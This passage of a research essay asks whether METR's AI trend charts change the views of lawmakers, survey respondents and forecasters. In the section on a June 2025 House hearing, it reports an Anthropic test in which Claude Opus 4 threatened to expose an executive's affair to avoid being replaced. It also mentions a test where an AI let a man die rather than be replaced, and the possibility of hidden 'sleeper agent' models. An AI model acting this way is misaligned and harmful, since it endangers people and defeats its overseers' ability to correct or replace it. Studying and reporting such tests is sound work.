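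It is harder to find out how readers interpret the figures themselves. In 2015 McMahon, Stauffacher and Knutti tested how well people understood a scenario graph from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments. Such a graph combines uncertainty about how much people will emit with uncertainty about how the climate will respond, and a reader who confuses the two will misjudge how much depends on policy. The METR figures also combine several uncertainties, including each model's horizon, the trend, and how well software tasks represent other work. A comparable test would show officials the Council's chart and ask how often Opus 4.5 fails at a five-hour task, how far off the estimate could be, and what the chart implies about jobs outside software. Someone who fails this test may still have changed their beliefs after seeing the chart,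 but not for the reasons METR's data provide.

### Backing, the India summit and decisions

Bengio and colleagues cite the trend in a report about misuse, malfunctions and disruption, while the Council of Economic Advisers cites it in a report that praises deregulation and faster building of data centres. Both accept the same fact about AI progress but differ over what to do about it, so the citations and policies don't show whether the chart changed anyone's mind.

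The Safety Report opens with forewords by two ministers, who had over a hundred pages of evidence to draw on but wrote mainly about what their governments already wanted. Kanishka Narayan, the UK minister for AI, writes that the pace of progress makes a shared understanding of what AI can do necessary, and expects this understanding to build trust and help people adopt the technology. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, stresses fair access to computing power and data for the Global South. Neither mentions a task length or a doubling time.

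Governments backed the report mostly by nominating experts to its advisory panel. The panel's list has 29 countries, including China, India, Japan, France and the UK, plus the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations. The United States is not on it, although American companies develop most of the leading models. Nominating an expert is a weak form of agreement, because the panel gave only technical feedback and the report carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. We can't infer from the list that 29 governments believe in the seven-month doubling, or that the American government doubts it. White House economists had published the same figure a few weeks before.

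The report's organisers wanted it to influence the AI Impact Summit that India hosted in February 2026. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the press release of 3 February, said the findings would "inform discussions" there, and Narayan wrote that the summit would showcase the report. Both statements predate the summit and express intent. Evidence of an effect would have to come from the summit itself, such as a draft declaration that changed after delegates read the capabilities chapter, or a delegation that gave the trend as its reason for accepting a commitment. A mention of the report in a speech would count only as uptake.

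The pace of progress did lead to one publicly explained decision, which was to publish more often. In his foreword to the October update, Bengio wrote that AI was moving too quickly for a yearly report to keep up, so his group had started to issue shorter updates in between. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* makes the same point in its headline and supports it with other trends. In one study, for instance, leading models' success rate at exploiting known software weaknesses on the first attempt rose from below 10% to almost 30% during 2025. Neither the foreword nor the headline singles out the METR series, so it may have been one influence among many. The people who made the decision also study AI progress professionally, so they were probably easier to convince than officials in a finance ministry.

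The American policies run in the other direction. The Council expects measures such as deregulation and the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending law, to improve the country's position on investment, performance and adoption. Congress passed that law in July 2025, six months before the Council published its chart. Lawmakers may have known about METR's work by then, but the Council's report cannot have persuaded them. The Council used the chart to help justify a course the administration had already taken.

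Bengio and colleagues describe AI companies making decisions directly from evidence about AI capabilities, but that evidence was not a trend. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude 4 Opus with stronger protections because it could not rule out from its tests that the model had reached a danger threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI did much the same with GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent because it could not rule out that they would help novices make biological weapons. Google DeepMind added safeguards to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think when it found an early warning sign in its tests. Each company had a result for a particular model, a specific harm to consider and a release date by which it had to decide.

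Vaishnaw's foreword mentions "if-then" commitments, in which a developer or government promises to take a stated precaution once AI reaches a stated capability. A time horizon could trigger such a promise, and anyone could then check whether the figure had led to the decision. But the threshold would have to specify a success rate, a set of tasks and a rule for handling uncertainty. For instance, Opus 4.6 would have crossed an eight-hour threshold on METR's central estimate of 12 hours, but not on the lower end of its interval.

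## Trend data in legislative hearings and lawmakers' statements

Legislators question witnesses in public, so hearing transcripts record both the evidence witnesses offered and the evidence members asked about. In the US House of Representatives, each witness usually reads a five-minute statement and submits a longer one in writing. Members then take turns asking questions for five minutes each, so any member who found a trend in AI progress striking can bring it up.

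Three House hearings from 2025 and 2026 show what some members did with evidence about AI progress. They are too few to show how often Congress hears about AI trends, and members of the British, European or Australian parliaments may behave differently.

### METR's figures before a House subcommittee

On 17 September 2025 a House subcommittee on cybersecurity and technology held a hearing on the future of AI. According to the transcript, *Shaping Tomorrow* (House Oversight Committee, 2025), Samuel Hammond, an economist at the policy group Foundation for American Innovation, cited METR. He said the length of tasks AI agents can perform doubles "roughly every four to seven months" and that this trend had held for six years. He added that GPT-5 could do tasks that take engineers two hours and 17 minutes, so agents that could do a full eight-hour day's task were only two doublings, or eight to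 14 months, away.

Hammond conflated the six-year average doubling time of about seven months, from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), with the four-month doubling time for recent models. He also didn't mention that METR's time estimates are for a 50% success rate. His projection of eight to 14 months from the hearing, or May to November 2026, still held up well. METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, though very uncertain, had passed eight hours by February 2026.

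He used the trend to argue that very powerful AI could arrive soon. On that basis, he recommended that the government monitor the most advanced systems in real time, tighten export controls on chips, invest in ways to control AI and prepare for new forms of government. The METR figures support the urgency of these recommendations, but they don't show whether export controls work.

No member mentioned METR, task lengths or doubling times in two rounds of questions. Two members asked how soon powerful AI would arrive, which people often use the chart to predict. Nancy Mace, the Republican chairwoman, asked about Elon Musk's claim that the "singularity" could come as early as 2026. Hammond defined the singularity as the point when AI systems can build their own successors. He called 2026 "pretty aggressive" but expected something like it within the decade.

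Hammond didn't go back to METR's figures either. He said he leaned towards 2029, the date the futurist Ray Kurzweil gave for human-level AI in a 1999 book, and that current trend lines suggested Kurzweil was right. A few minutes later another Republican, John McGuire, told Hammond that Hammond had said the singularity would come in 2026, but that was Musk's date, from earlier in the exchange.

Other members brought their own evidence. Eric Burlison quoted the mathematician I. J. Good on the "intelligence explosion" and entered into the record an article about AlphaEvolve, a Google system that designs algorithms. Eli Crane cited chief executives' warnings that AI would replace 30% of the workforce by 2045. A date or a number of lost jobs may be easier to use in a five-minute exchange than a doubling time, because listeners have to work out for themselves what a doubling time means for people.

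### A film clip and a blackmail test

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025) is the transcript of a hearing held on 25 June 2025, three months before Hammond testified. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip that he said was from *The Matrix* and described it as humankind fighting a rogue AI army. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, then told members about a test in which the company gave its model Claude Opus 4 a job at a fictional firm. The model had access to emails implying that an executive who was having an affair would soon replace it. In some runs, it threatened to reveal the affair.

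Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked Clark whether he should worry that his own computer could turn on him. Clark said no, because AI companies do this research and publish it. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese model could behave one way for six months and differently afterwards. Clark said that developers could build such a "sleeper agent" into a model and that it would be very hard to find. Dunn replied, "I am not sure I feel a lot better." Krishnamoorthi raised another Anthropic test, in which an AI let a man die to avoid being replaced, and pressed Clark until he confirmed it.

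None of the first eight members to ask questions cited a measured trend in what AI can do, though some argued from other data. Krishnamoorthi showed a chart of Nvidia's revenue to argue that export controls had not hurt the chipmaker. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, defended tax credits for clean energy by comparing more than 400 gigawatts of new Chinese power capacity in 2024 with just over 50 in the United States. The witnesses had not offered a capability trend in their opening statements, so we can't conclude that members heard one and preferred the blackmail story. The September hearing is the better test because Hammond did offer a capability trend.

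Clark also said that AI resembling a "country of geniuses in a data center" could be possible by late 2026 or early 2027, and that Congress therefore had little time to act. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked him to comment on a proposal to stop states from regulating AI. Clark replied that Congress should keep the option of state rules if it had no federal framework. Moulton said he hoped this would inform his colleagues' votes that week.

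This exchange comes closer than the others to linking a forecast with a vote. But Moulton had explained his objection to the proposal before Clark answered, and called on Clark because he saw him nodding. Congress rejected the proposal, though nothing in the hearing links that result to Clark's date. Hammond repeated the date in September, so it reached a second committee.

Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said he suspected that what members had heard that day had "scared the hell out of many" of them. He then asked whether too much attention to safety would slow the United States down in its race with China. His remark suggests that a hearing can make members see more risk, and it also shows that a frightened legislator may want AI developers to go faster.

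Observers disagreed about how much the hearing had achieved. The forecaster Peter Wildeford called it the most serious discussion of artificial general intelligence in the history of Congress. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes Wildeford in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, thought rehearsed talk about beating China took up most of the time, but he saw signs of growing awareness, such as a question from Nathaniel Moran of Texas about AI systems that do their own research. Both writers want Congress to take advanced AI seriously, and they were judging from what members said aloud.

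### Predictable models in June 2026

By the following summer Anthropic had built Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company shared it only with selected organisations. On 4 June 2026 a House Homeland Security subcommittee held a hearing on AI and cybersecurity. One witness was Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by Anthropic and other leading AI companies. His main point about capabilities was that they should not have surprised anyone.

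*Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026) uses a forecast from early 2025 as evidence. Researchers had extended the trend in scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, and predicted that the best score would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Anthropic reported 93% for Mythos. Meserole called the forecast "largely on point".

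The forecast was good, but that doesn't rule out a jump. Near the top of a scale, a small difference in scores can mean a large relative difference in failure rates. Mythos failed 7% of the tasks, about half the 13% the forecast implied and about a third of the 20% the other leading models failed. In addition, the test measures how well a model fixes software, while the subcommittee was asking about hacking. On AISI's own cybersecurity tasks, Mythos performed well above the trend.

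Meserole also listed security flaws that AI had found in real software: one in the summer of 2024, 15 in the spring of 2025 and about 20 that summer. Another witness, the security entrepreneur Jack Cable, told the same subcommittee that Anthropic had disclosed 1,500 flaws found with Mythos. These counts come from projects of very different sizes, so they don't form a proper trend line, but a rise from 20 to 1,500 in under a year doesn't seem predictable.

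The transcript in Hendrix (2026), *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, shows that Meserole repeated the main claim aloud. In the first round of questions, none of the four members asked him about it or addressed a question to him by name. In the second round, he cited another trend, saying that foreign models used to match American ones after 12 to 18 months and now did so after four to six. He used this to argue for stopping foreign developers from training their models on the outputs of American ones. Vince Fong of California, the member who had prompted him, moved on to whether the United States should release more open models.

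Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, based his argument on a single model, Mythos. He said Anthropic had warned the government and technology companies before any wider release, but the next developer might sell such a model to the highest bidder. He wanted the government to consider making its checks on new models mandatory. He evidently didn't need trend data to make this case, though a trend would have added a reason to hurry.

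Meserole wrote that policymakers' awareness of the trajectory of AI's cyber capabilities had been "relatively low". He cited no survey, and he was recommending better channels for sharing information, which his organisation provides, but his job involves working with policymakers. If he was right, many policymakers had not absorbed the cyber trend even though official reports had printed the charts for months.

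### What lawmakers say moved them

Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, gave the clearest account of being surprised by what he saw. He told the September hearing that he went to a job fair in his district expecting to meet laid-off federal workers. He met some, but even more IT students and graduates who could not find work. Years earlier, he had discussed automation as an adviser in the Obama White House, when it still seemed "a little bit theoretical". Now he said it was not theoretical at all, and he raised job losses every time he spoke.

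He may have been wrong about the cause, since companies can stop hiring graduates for many reasons. The METR chart can't help show why they stopped, because it doesn't measure hiring. Research on AI at work could help, such as the trials and adoption surveys described in Rinehart (2026), *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, testimony to a Senate committee.

Magaziner based his account on private conversations. He said some of the world's largest financial institutions had told him in recent weeks that Mythos had found thousands of weaknesses in their systems. At the same hearing, Delia Ramirez, an Illinois Democrat, said models like Mythos had moved "even the president" to admit that AI carries security risks. Two days before the hearing, President Trump had signed an order that set up voluntary government access to new models. Ramirez, a political opponent of Trump,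 was guessing at his reasons, but she too pointed to models like Mythos rather than to a trend.

When Carson, an Indiana Democrat, opened a hearing in 2026, he said the June 2025 hearing had made very clear how high the stakes were in the competition with China. The chairman had said much the same in the first minute of the 2025 hearing, before any witness spoke.

None of these lawmakers credited a chart with changing their minds. This is weak evidence that charts didn't influence them, because politicians choose examples that work on an audience, and a member persuaded by a graph might still talk about a job fair. People are also often poor judges of what changed their minds.

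### Trends in the case for a bill

A US bill can open with "findings", a list of facts that its sponsors offer as reasons to pass it. If the findings included a doubling time, that would show that the drafters had used the trend. It would be weaker evidence that the trend had persuaded the sponsors, because they usually know what they want a bill to do before anyone drafts its justification.

Sponsors also defend their bills in hearings, where their reasons have varied by bill. John Moolenaar, who chaired the June 2025 hearing, supported his Chip Security Act by pointing to smuggled chips. Krishnamoorthi argued for keeping Chinese models out of the federal government by displaying the privacy policy of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that stores users' data in China. He presented his planned AGI Safety Act, which would require advanced AI to conform to human values, after the film clip and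 a report that OpenAI's chief scientist had wanted to build a bunker.

Senator Ted Cruz announced a bill on 10 September 2025 that would let companies apply for two-year waivers from federal rules on AI. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2026), he presented it as a way to win the race with China. None of the four senators who made opening statements that day cited a trend in AI capabilities.

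Most of these bills don't depend on a trend chart. The case for tracking chips rests on whether smugglers divert them, and the case against DeepSeek rests on where the data goes. The urgency of the AGI Safety Act, however, depends on how soon AGI will exist. If trend charts influence legislation, that influence is most likely to appear in bills like this one.

### Why testimony is weak evidence of persuasion

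The parties choose the witnesses. The House Oversight Committee labels Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution a "Minority Witness", meaning the Democrats invited her. She told members she was far more sceptical than Hammond about artificial general intelligence. When a committee invites someone who will say that AI is advancing quickly, it may do so because of what its leaders already believe.

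Members also prepare before the testimony. Krishnamoorthi's staff had already put the same question to Claude and DeepSeek and made posters of the answers. Dunn knew about the blackmail test from Clark's newsletter. Their questions show what had already caught their attention, and a hearing lets them use it in public.

Many lawmakers had settled their positions long before the hearings. Hendrix (2025), in *Transcript*, wrote that members and witnesses at a House hearing in May 2025 "sounded many familiar notes", with Republicans attacking Europe's AI law and stressing the need to stay ahead of China. Lima-Strong (2026), in *Transcript*, reported that eight months later Democrats attacked the White House for its campaign against AI rules in American states and abroad.

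Lawmakers' silence about trend data is also hard to interpret. In June 2025, Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, used the last seconds of her questioning time to speak about superintelligence and left no time for an answer. Moulton ran out of time and asked Clark to reply in writing. A member who ignored METR's figures in September could have looked up the chart that evening, and the transcript would not show it.

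Much of the persuading probably happens outside hearings. Krishnamoorthi mentioned an earlier meeting at which Clark had described giving Claude his diary and asking it what he had left out. Andy Ogles, who chaired the 2026 hearing, said his committee had spent months in hearings, briefings and round tables with AI companies. Private meetings give members more time to ask what a chart means and to admit that they hadn't known. These meetings usually leave no public transcript, so researchers have to ask legislators whether a chart changed their minds, preferably in an experiment.

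## Survey experiments that told people how fast AI is coming

Researchers can use survey experiments to measure how much new information changes people's views, which hearing transcripts don't show. In the most relevant published study, Anil Menon of UC Merced and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University varied what they told people about how soon AI would arrive. They ran the experiment in March 2024 and published it in the *Journal of Politics*. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) includes the paper's abstract.

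### The same job losses on three dates

Menon and Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults. Three groups read a short text in which experts predicted that advances in machine learning and robotics could replace workers ranging from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. One group read that this "transformative AI" would arrive in 2026, another in 2030 and the third in 2060. A control group got no date. Respondents then estimated when their own and other people's jobs would be automated and how confident they were, according to UC Merced's press release *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). They also rated their worry about losing work and their support for several policies.

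Shorter timelines generally didn't make people more concerned about job loss. They also didn't raise support for a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone), limits on automation or job retraining. When Menon and Zhang pooled the three groups and compared them with the control group, they found more concern about technological unemployment but no change in policy preferences.

The control group probably read no prediction of job losses. If so, the pooled result measures the effect of hearing that experts expect AI to replace teachers and nurses. Only the comparison between dates isolates the effect of how soon they expect it to happen. Trend charts are mostly about pace, so that comparison is the relevant one, and Menon and Zhang found no effect there.

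The press release says that shorter timelines made respondents "slightly more anxious" about losing their jobs. The abstract doesn't support that, and the press release itself later says that only the 2060 text significantly raised worry. The researchers suggested that a distant date may have seemed more credible than an imminent one. That is plausible, but a significant effect in one group and a non-significant one in another don't show that the two effects differ. People who read a near date were not significantly more alarmed than people who read a distant one, and there is no good evidence that they were less alarmed.

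### What the study could have missed

If Menon and Zhang split their sample equally, each group had 610 people. The minimum detectable effect between two dates, using the formula given earlier, is then about 0.16 standard deviations, or eight percentage points on a yes-or-no question that splits opinion evenly. Groups of moderately uneven size, such as 550 and 670, would barely change this figure.

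Eight points is a large effect for a few sentences of text. If the 2026 text really raised support for a basic income by five points more than the 2060 text did, a study of this size would find a significant difference only about four times in ten. Pooling the three groups compares 1,830 people with 610 and lowers the detectable effect to 0.13 standard deviations. This may be part of the reason the pooled texts had a clear effect on concern.

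We should also expect a small effect if people treat a single forecast sensibly. For example, a respondent might think AI will automate her job in 2050 and give the experts' date a tenth of the weight in her new estimate. The 2026 text would move her estimate to mid-2047 and the 2060 text would move it to 2051, a gap of 3.4 years. If answers to this question have a standard deviation of 20 years, the gap is 0.17 standard deviations, the smallest difference the study could usually detect. If she gave the forecast a twentieth of the weight, the study would miss the difference about two times in three.

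Menon and Zhang concluded that Americans' beliefs about automation risks are "stubborn". That goes a little further than their data, because respondents who paid attention but didn't much trust the forecast would have given similar answers. The study is evidence against the idea that a nearer date alone produces a surge of support for government action, since an effect of 15 points would almost certainly have shown up.

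The result is also from early 2024, when readers of a text that dated mass job loss to 2026 had to believe in a huge change within three years. More recently, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) reported in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* that the average US worker sees a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. They asked a different question, so the two surveys can't be compared directly. But a repeat of the experiment would start with people who already take near-term job losses fairly seriously. They would probably find a near date more believable but also less new, so it's hard to guess whether the effect would be larger or smaller.

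### Messages that did change answers

Other researchers have shifted people's answers with short messages about AI, though none of those messages was mainly about pace. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in the weeks before the 2024 American election. Most respondents read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced three-paragraph statement about automation and AI from a fictitious politician, while a control group read no statement. Those who read one had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing, which made them read it carefully but also reinforced its message.

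In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4 points, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The pessimistic statement also made people 12 points more likely to mention job losses when they explained their view in their own words.

So a text about AI can change what people want from government. But the pessimistic politician had promised to protect workers from AI, and the next question was whether politicians should intervene. A chart of task lengths contains no such recommendation. The content of the statements may also have mattered less than having just thought about AI. All three statements, including the optimistic one, raised support for redistribution by about the same amount, with weaker evidence of the same pattern for regulation and education.

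Wanting the government to act also doesn't mean that people will act themselves. Battiston and colleagues asked people whether they would sign a petition about AI on Change.org, and 45% of the control group said they would. The pessimistic statement had raised demand for government intervention, but it didn't significantly change the share willing to sign. The other two statements lowered that share by about three percentage points. Only around 3% of respondents actually signed a petition.

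Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2026), in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, found much larger effects among 2,000 managers in the United States and the UK. In November 2025 each manager watched one of three videos, each about two minutes long. One summarised research on jobs AI could displace, another covered research on how AI raises productivity, and the control video gave neutral facts about AI companies, such as their headquarters locations.

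The video on job displacement lowered managers' intentions to adopt AI by 0.40 standard deviations and their willingness to advocate for it at work by 0.44. About two in three managers who saw it scored below the control group's average, compared with half of the control group. The video also lowered the number of people they planned to employ by 0.2 standard deviations, so they weren't simply choosing workers over machines. The productivity video had no detectable effect on average.

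The managers' earlier views probably explain much of this contrast. Over 70% already felt positive about AI, and only 13% expected it mainly to displace workers. Evidence of displacement was news to most of them, unlike evidence of productivity gains. The productivity video did raise advocacy by about 0.2 standard deviations where teams rarely used AI.

In a pilot with about 300 managers, Merritt and colleagues showed the control group a video about the historical development of AI. They replaced it because they worried that it might itself change what managers believed about productivity. Their concern is relevant to trend charts, which also present a brief history of AI.

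News headlines can affect people's views of more extreme dangers. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the UK between February and June 2024. Some respondents saw five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival (an existential risk). Other groups saw headlines about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten all the headlines from real ones in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in content but not in tone.

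The existential-risk headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Hoes and Gilardi also used a ten-point scale in the third experiment, where the effect was 0.31 points, about half as large relative to the length of the scale. That effect was no longer significant after they corrected for the number of tests, which was important because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance.

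Hoes and Gilardi's question about capability combined two beliefs by asking how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each harm. Someone could give a higher rating because they now thought AI was more powerful, without thinking a disaster was any more likely. Hoes and Gilardi noticed the problem and asked about likelihood and impact separately in the later experiments. Anyone testing a trend chart would need to do the same, because the chart is direct evidence of what AI can do but only indirect evidence of what will go wrong.

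Differences in the experiments' size don't explain why only some researchers found effects. The smallest detectable effects in the table come from the earlier formula, and "about" marks group sizes inferred from the planned split.

| Comparison | People in each group | Smallest effect usually detected (standard deviations) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menon and Zhang: one date against another | about 610 and 610 | 0.16 | Generally no difference |
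| Menon and Zhang: all three dates against control | about 1,830 and 610 | 0.13 | More concern about jobs, no change in policy views |
| Battiston and colleagues: pessimistic statement against control | 2,650 and 3,304 | 0.07 | Demand for intervention up 0.14 |
| Merritt and colleagues: displacement video against control | about 600 and 800 | 0.15 | Intention to adopt AI down 0.40 |
| Hoes and Gilardi, third experiment: existential-risk headlines against control | about 1,200 and 1,200 | 0.11 | Perceived capability up 0.25 points out of 5 |

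Merritt and colleagues could detect effects about as small as Menon and Zhang could, and they found one more than twice that size. But with groups of 610, a study would miss an effect as large as that of Battiston and colleagues' pessimistic statement about three times in ten, and the smaller effect of their balanced statement about seven times in ten. Menon and Zhang's finding on policy therefore doesn't rule out an effect of the size that Battiston and colleagues reported.

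### Concern and policy don't always move together

Menon and Zhang's pooled texts raised concern without changing policy views, but other researchers have found the reverse. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had some of 1,041 working-age adults in the UK use generative AI. Those who did felt no more at risk and became more positive about the technology, yet they also became more supportive of progressive social policy. Measuring only perceived risk would have missed this political effect.

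Policy views can also change when a message addresses the problem a policy is meant to fix. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, surveyed 2,142 Americans and found that positive messages about AI's effect on the environment lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies. Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anelli and colleagues (2025) showed workers videos of a language model doing the most frequent core task of their occupation. The videos affected support for regulating AI and taxing automation but not for ordinary redistribution.

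A forecast of when AI will arrive is a weaker reason to support any particular policy. Someone who believes that AI will take many jobs by 2030 still has to decide whether a basic income would help, whether the country could afford it and whether the government would run it well. Menon and Zhang's texts gave no information on these questions, and the METR chart gives none either.

### Who changes, and for how long

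Most of these researchers asked their questions within minutes of delivering the message. Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of their respondents again about two months later and found no difference between the groups on whether politicians should intervene. That suggests the effect faded, but with the smaller sample they could easily have missed an effect that had only shrunk by half. If people dropped out at similar rates in every group, the smallest detectable difference between the pessimistic and control groups was about seven points, slightly more than the original effect.

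Donald Trump's election and the fall of Germany's government also came between the two surveys, which probably made the fictional politician's statement harder to remember. Battiston and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that facts have longer-lasting effects than priming, which brings a subject to mind without adding much information. A chart contains facts, so its effect might last longer than the effect they measured, though nobody seems to have tested this for AI.

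Only 24% of Battiston's control group knew that language models such as ChatGPT work by prediction, even though a correct answer could earn them money. Greater familiarity with AI might change people's views. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard before and after an hour of talk and discussion about whether advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate of the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

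Estimates rose by 12 points among people who said they had known little about the argument, and by 3 points among those who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. This fits the idea that information changes newcomers' views most, but the study is weak evidence for it. It had no control group, the audience had chosen to hear about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Soares co-wrote both the book and the study. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the event, so people startled by the argument might have been more likely to say they hadn't known it.

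### No published test of a trend chart

Steinhardt, who writes about AI safety, suggested that the METR chart could orient strategy on AI risk as the Keeling Curve did for the climate (cited in Fithian). The Keeling Curve is the record of rising carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. But no published survey experiment appears to have shown respondents an AI trend chart.

Fossett (2026) registered a trial called *Anticipating AI* with colleagues at Johns Hopkins, Harvard Business School and Northwestern to study "beliefs about technological progress and learning decisions." They planned to finish on 30 September 2026 and don't appear to have reported any results. They have kept the design and sample size confidential to prevent participants from learning them, so outsiders can't tell whether any participants see a chart.

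Other registered trials test something else. Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, planned to show 1,500 people videos on how technology can replace or complement human labour, with a video about an unrelated economic theorem as the control. They also planned to remind a random half of respondents of "the advances in AI tools" before asking questions. This measures how much answers depend on having AI in mind, but the reminder contains no information about how fast those advances have come. *Generative AI, the Future of Work, and Policy Preferences* assigns online workers and freelancers, mainly in poorer countries, to one of six information treatments about AI.

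*In AI We Trust?*, a University of Groningen trial that ended in April 2024, is closer in subject because it gave Americans news of AI progress in linguistics, medicine and dating. But it measured trust in AI, and readers can't learn from a news story about one advance how quickly the next will follow.

One survey asked members of the public about METR's own measure. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the public's median forecast was that the longest 80% time horizon would double from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to three hours by the end of the year. But their median date for a horizon of eight hours was 2037. If the horizon kept doubling at the rate they expected for 2026, it would reach eight hours around the end of 2027. The survey didn't compare people who saw the chart with people who didn't, so we can't tell whether respondents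 doubted that the trend would last or just didn't calculate when it would reach eight hours.

### A date in words and a line on a chart

The second possibility is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, list it among the barriers to public engagement with warnings about AI. They work partly for a campaigning foundation, and in their message tests with 1,063 people, talk of nearer harms such as lost jobs did better. Readers don't have to work out the growth themselves if a chart extends its line to 2030 or if they are given a date. Researchers have compared charts with text on other subjects, but apparently not on the pace of AI.

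Menon and Zhang's respondents also had only the word of unnamed experts for a date that many of them must have found odd, whereas someone looking at the METR chart can see seven years of measurements and decide whether the trend will continue. If the near dates failed because people didn't believe them, a chart might work better.

On the other hand, the METR chart doesn't show which jobs AI could replace, which should matter most to a worried employee. Menon and Zhang told people outright that AI could replace workers like nurses and teachers. A nurse who sees the METR chart could reasonably decide that it means very little for her job. If a direct prediction of job losses didn't change people's policy views, a chart of software tasks probably wouldn't change them much either.

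Both formats can also push different people in opposite directions. Someone who expects AI to take her job in 2035 should be reassured by experts who say 2060, while someone who never expects it should be alarmed. The METR chart might likewise calm a person who had assumed that AI could already do a month's work unsupervised. If these changes cancel out, the average change can be zero even though many people changed their minds. Battiston and colleagues could check for this because they asked people's opinions before showing them a statement. The optimistic statement lowered demand for intervention only among people who started out pessimistic, and the other two statements raised concern about job losses mostly among the optimists.

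## Experts and forecasters who follow the charts

Some forecasters publish dates for when they expect powerful AI to arrive and revise them as new data come in. Many of them follow METR's series closely, but it is hard to tell how much the series has changed their minds, because they also use the latest models, talk to the researchers who build them and read widely about AI.

### A scenario that came before the chart

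In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and then improve very quickly. JD Vance, the US vice-president, referred to the scenario in May 2025 when an interviewer asked him about AI, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), which relays a report in The Guardian.

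One of the scenario's authors, asked online about METR's chart, replied that the team had formed its views on timing, and mostly finished writing, before METR published it. The chart therefore did not influence the dates in the scenario, even though it came out a few weeks before the scenario did.

AI 2027's technical supplement, *Timelines Forecast* (2025), gives a different impression. It estimates when a company will build a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. Its first method extends METR's trend. The two accounts are compatible if the team added the chart to support dates it already believed. Someone who read only the supplement would probably have concluded that the chart changed the experts' minds.

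The same author also said that if the METR trend was already speeding up, this would be clear by the summer of 2025, and the author's dates would move earlier. Instead, the team's dates moved later. HotNews.ro reported in January 2026 that Kokotajlo and his colleagues now expected fully autonomous coding in the early 2030s. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, said many people had pushed their dates back over the past year as they realised how uneven AI's performance was.

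METR's line rose throughout that year. Forecasters have reason to move their dates earlier only if the line rises faster than they expected. Someone who had expected task lengths to double every two months should move their date later on learning that they double every four.

*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), a post from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, explains why its author lowered their estimate of the chance that AI research will be fully automated before 2028. The author had thought unusually fast progress in 2025 was quite possible, and it hadn't happened. The author also saw a reasonable case that METR's results made full automation by 2033 more likely, because they gave more reason to trust a fast doubling time, but gave this less weight.

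### Three revisions in 2026

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project again moved its forecasts to earlier dates. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) forecast when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They attributed much of the change to METR's revised task set and its results for new models. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5.

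METR's data can't show how long the 80% horizon must be before a company could do without its engineers, so Kokotajlo has to assume a length. He also lowered that assumption, from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

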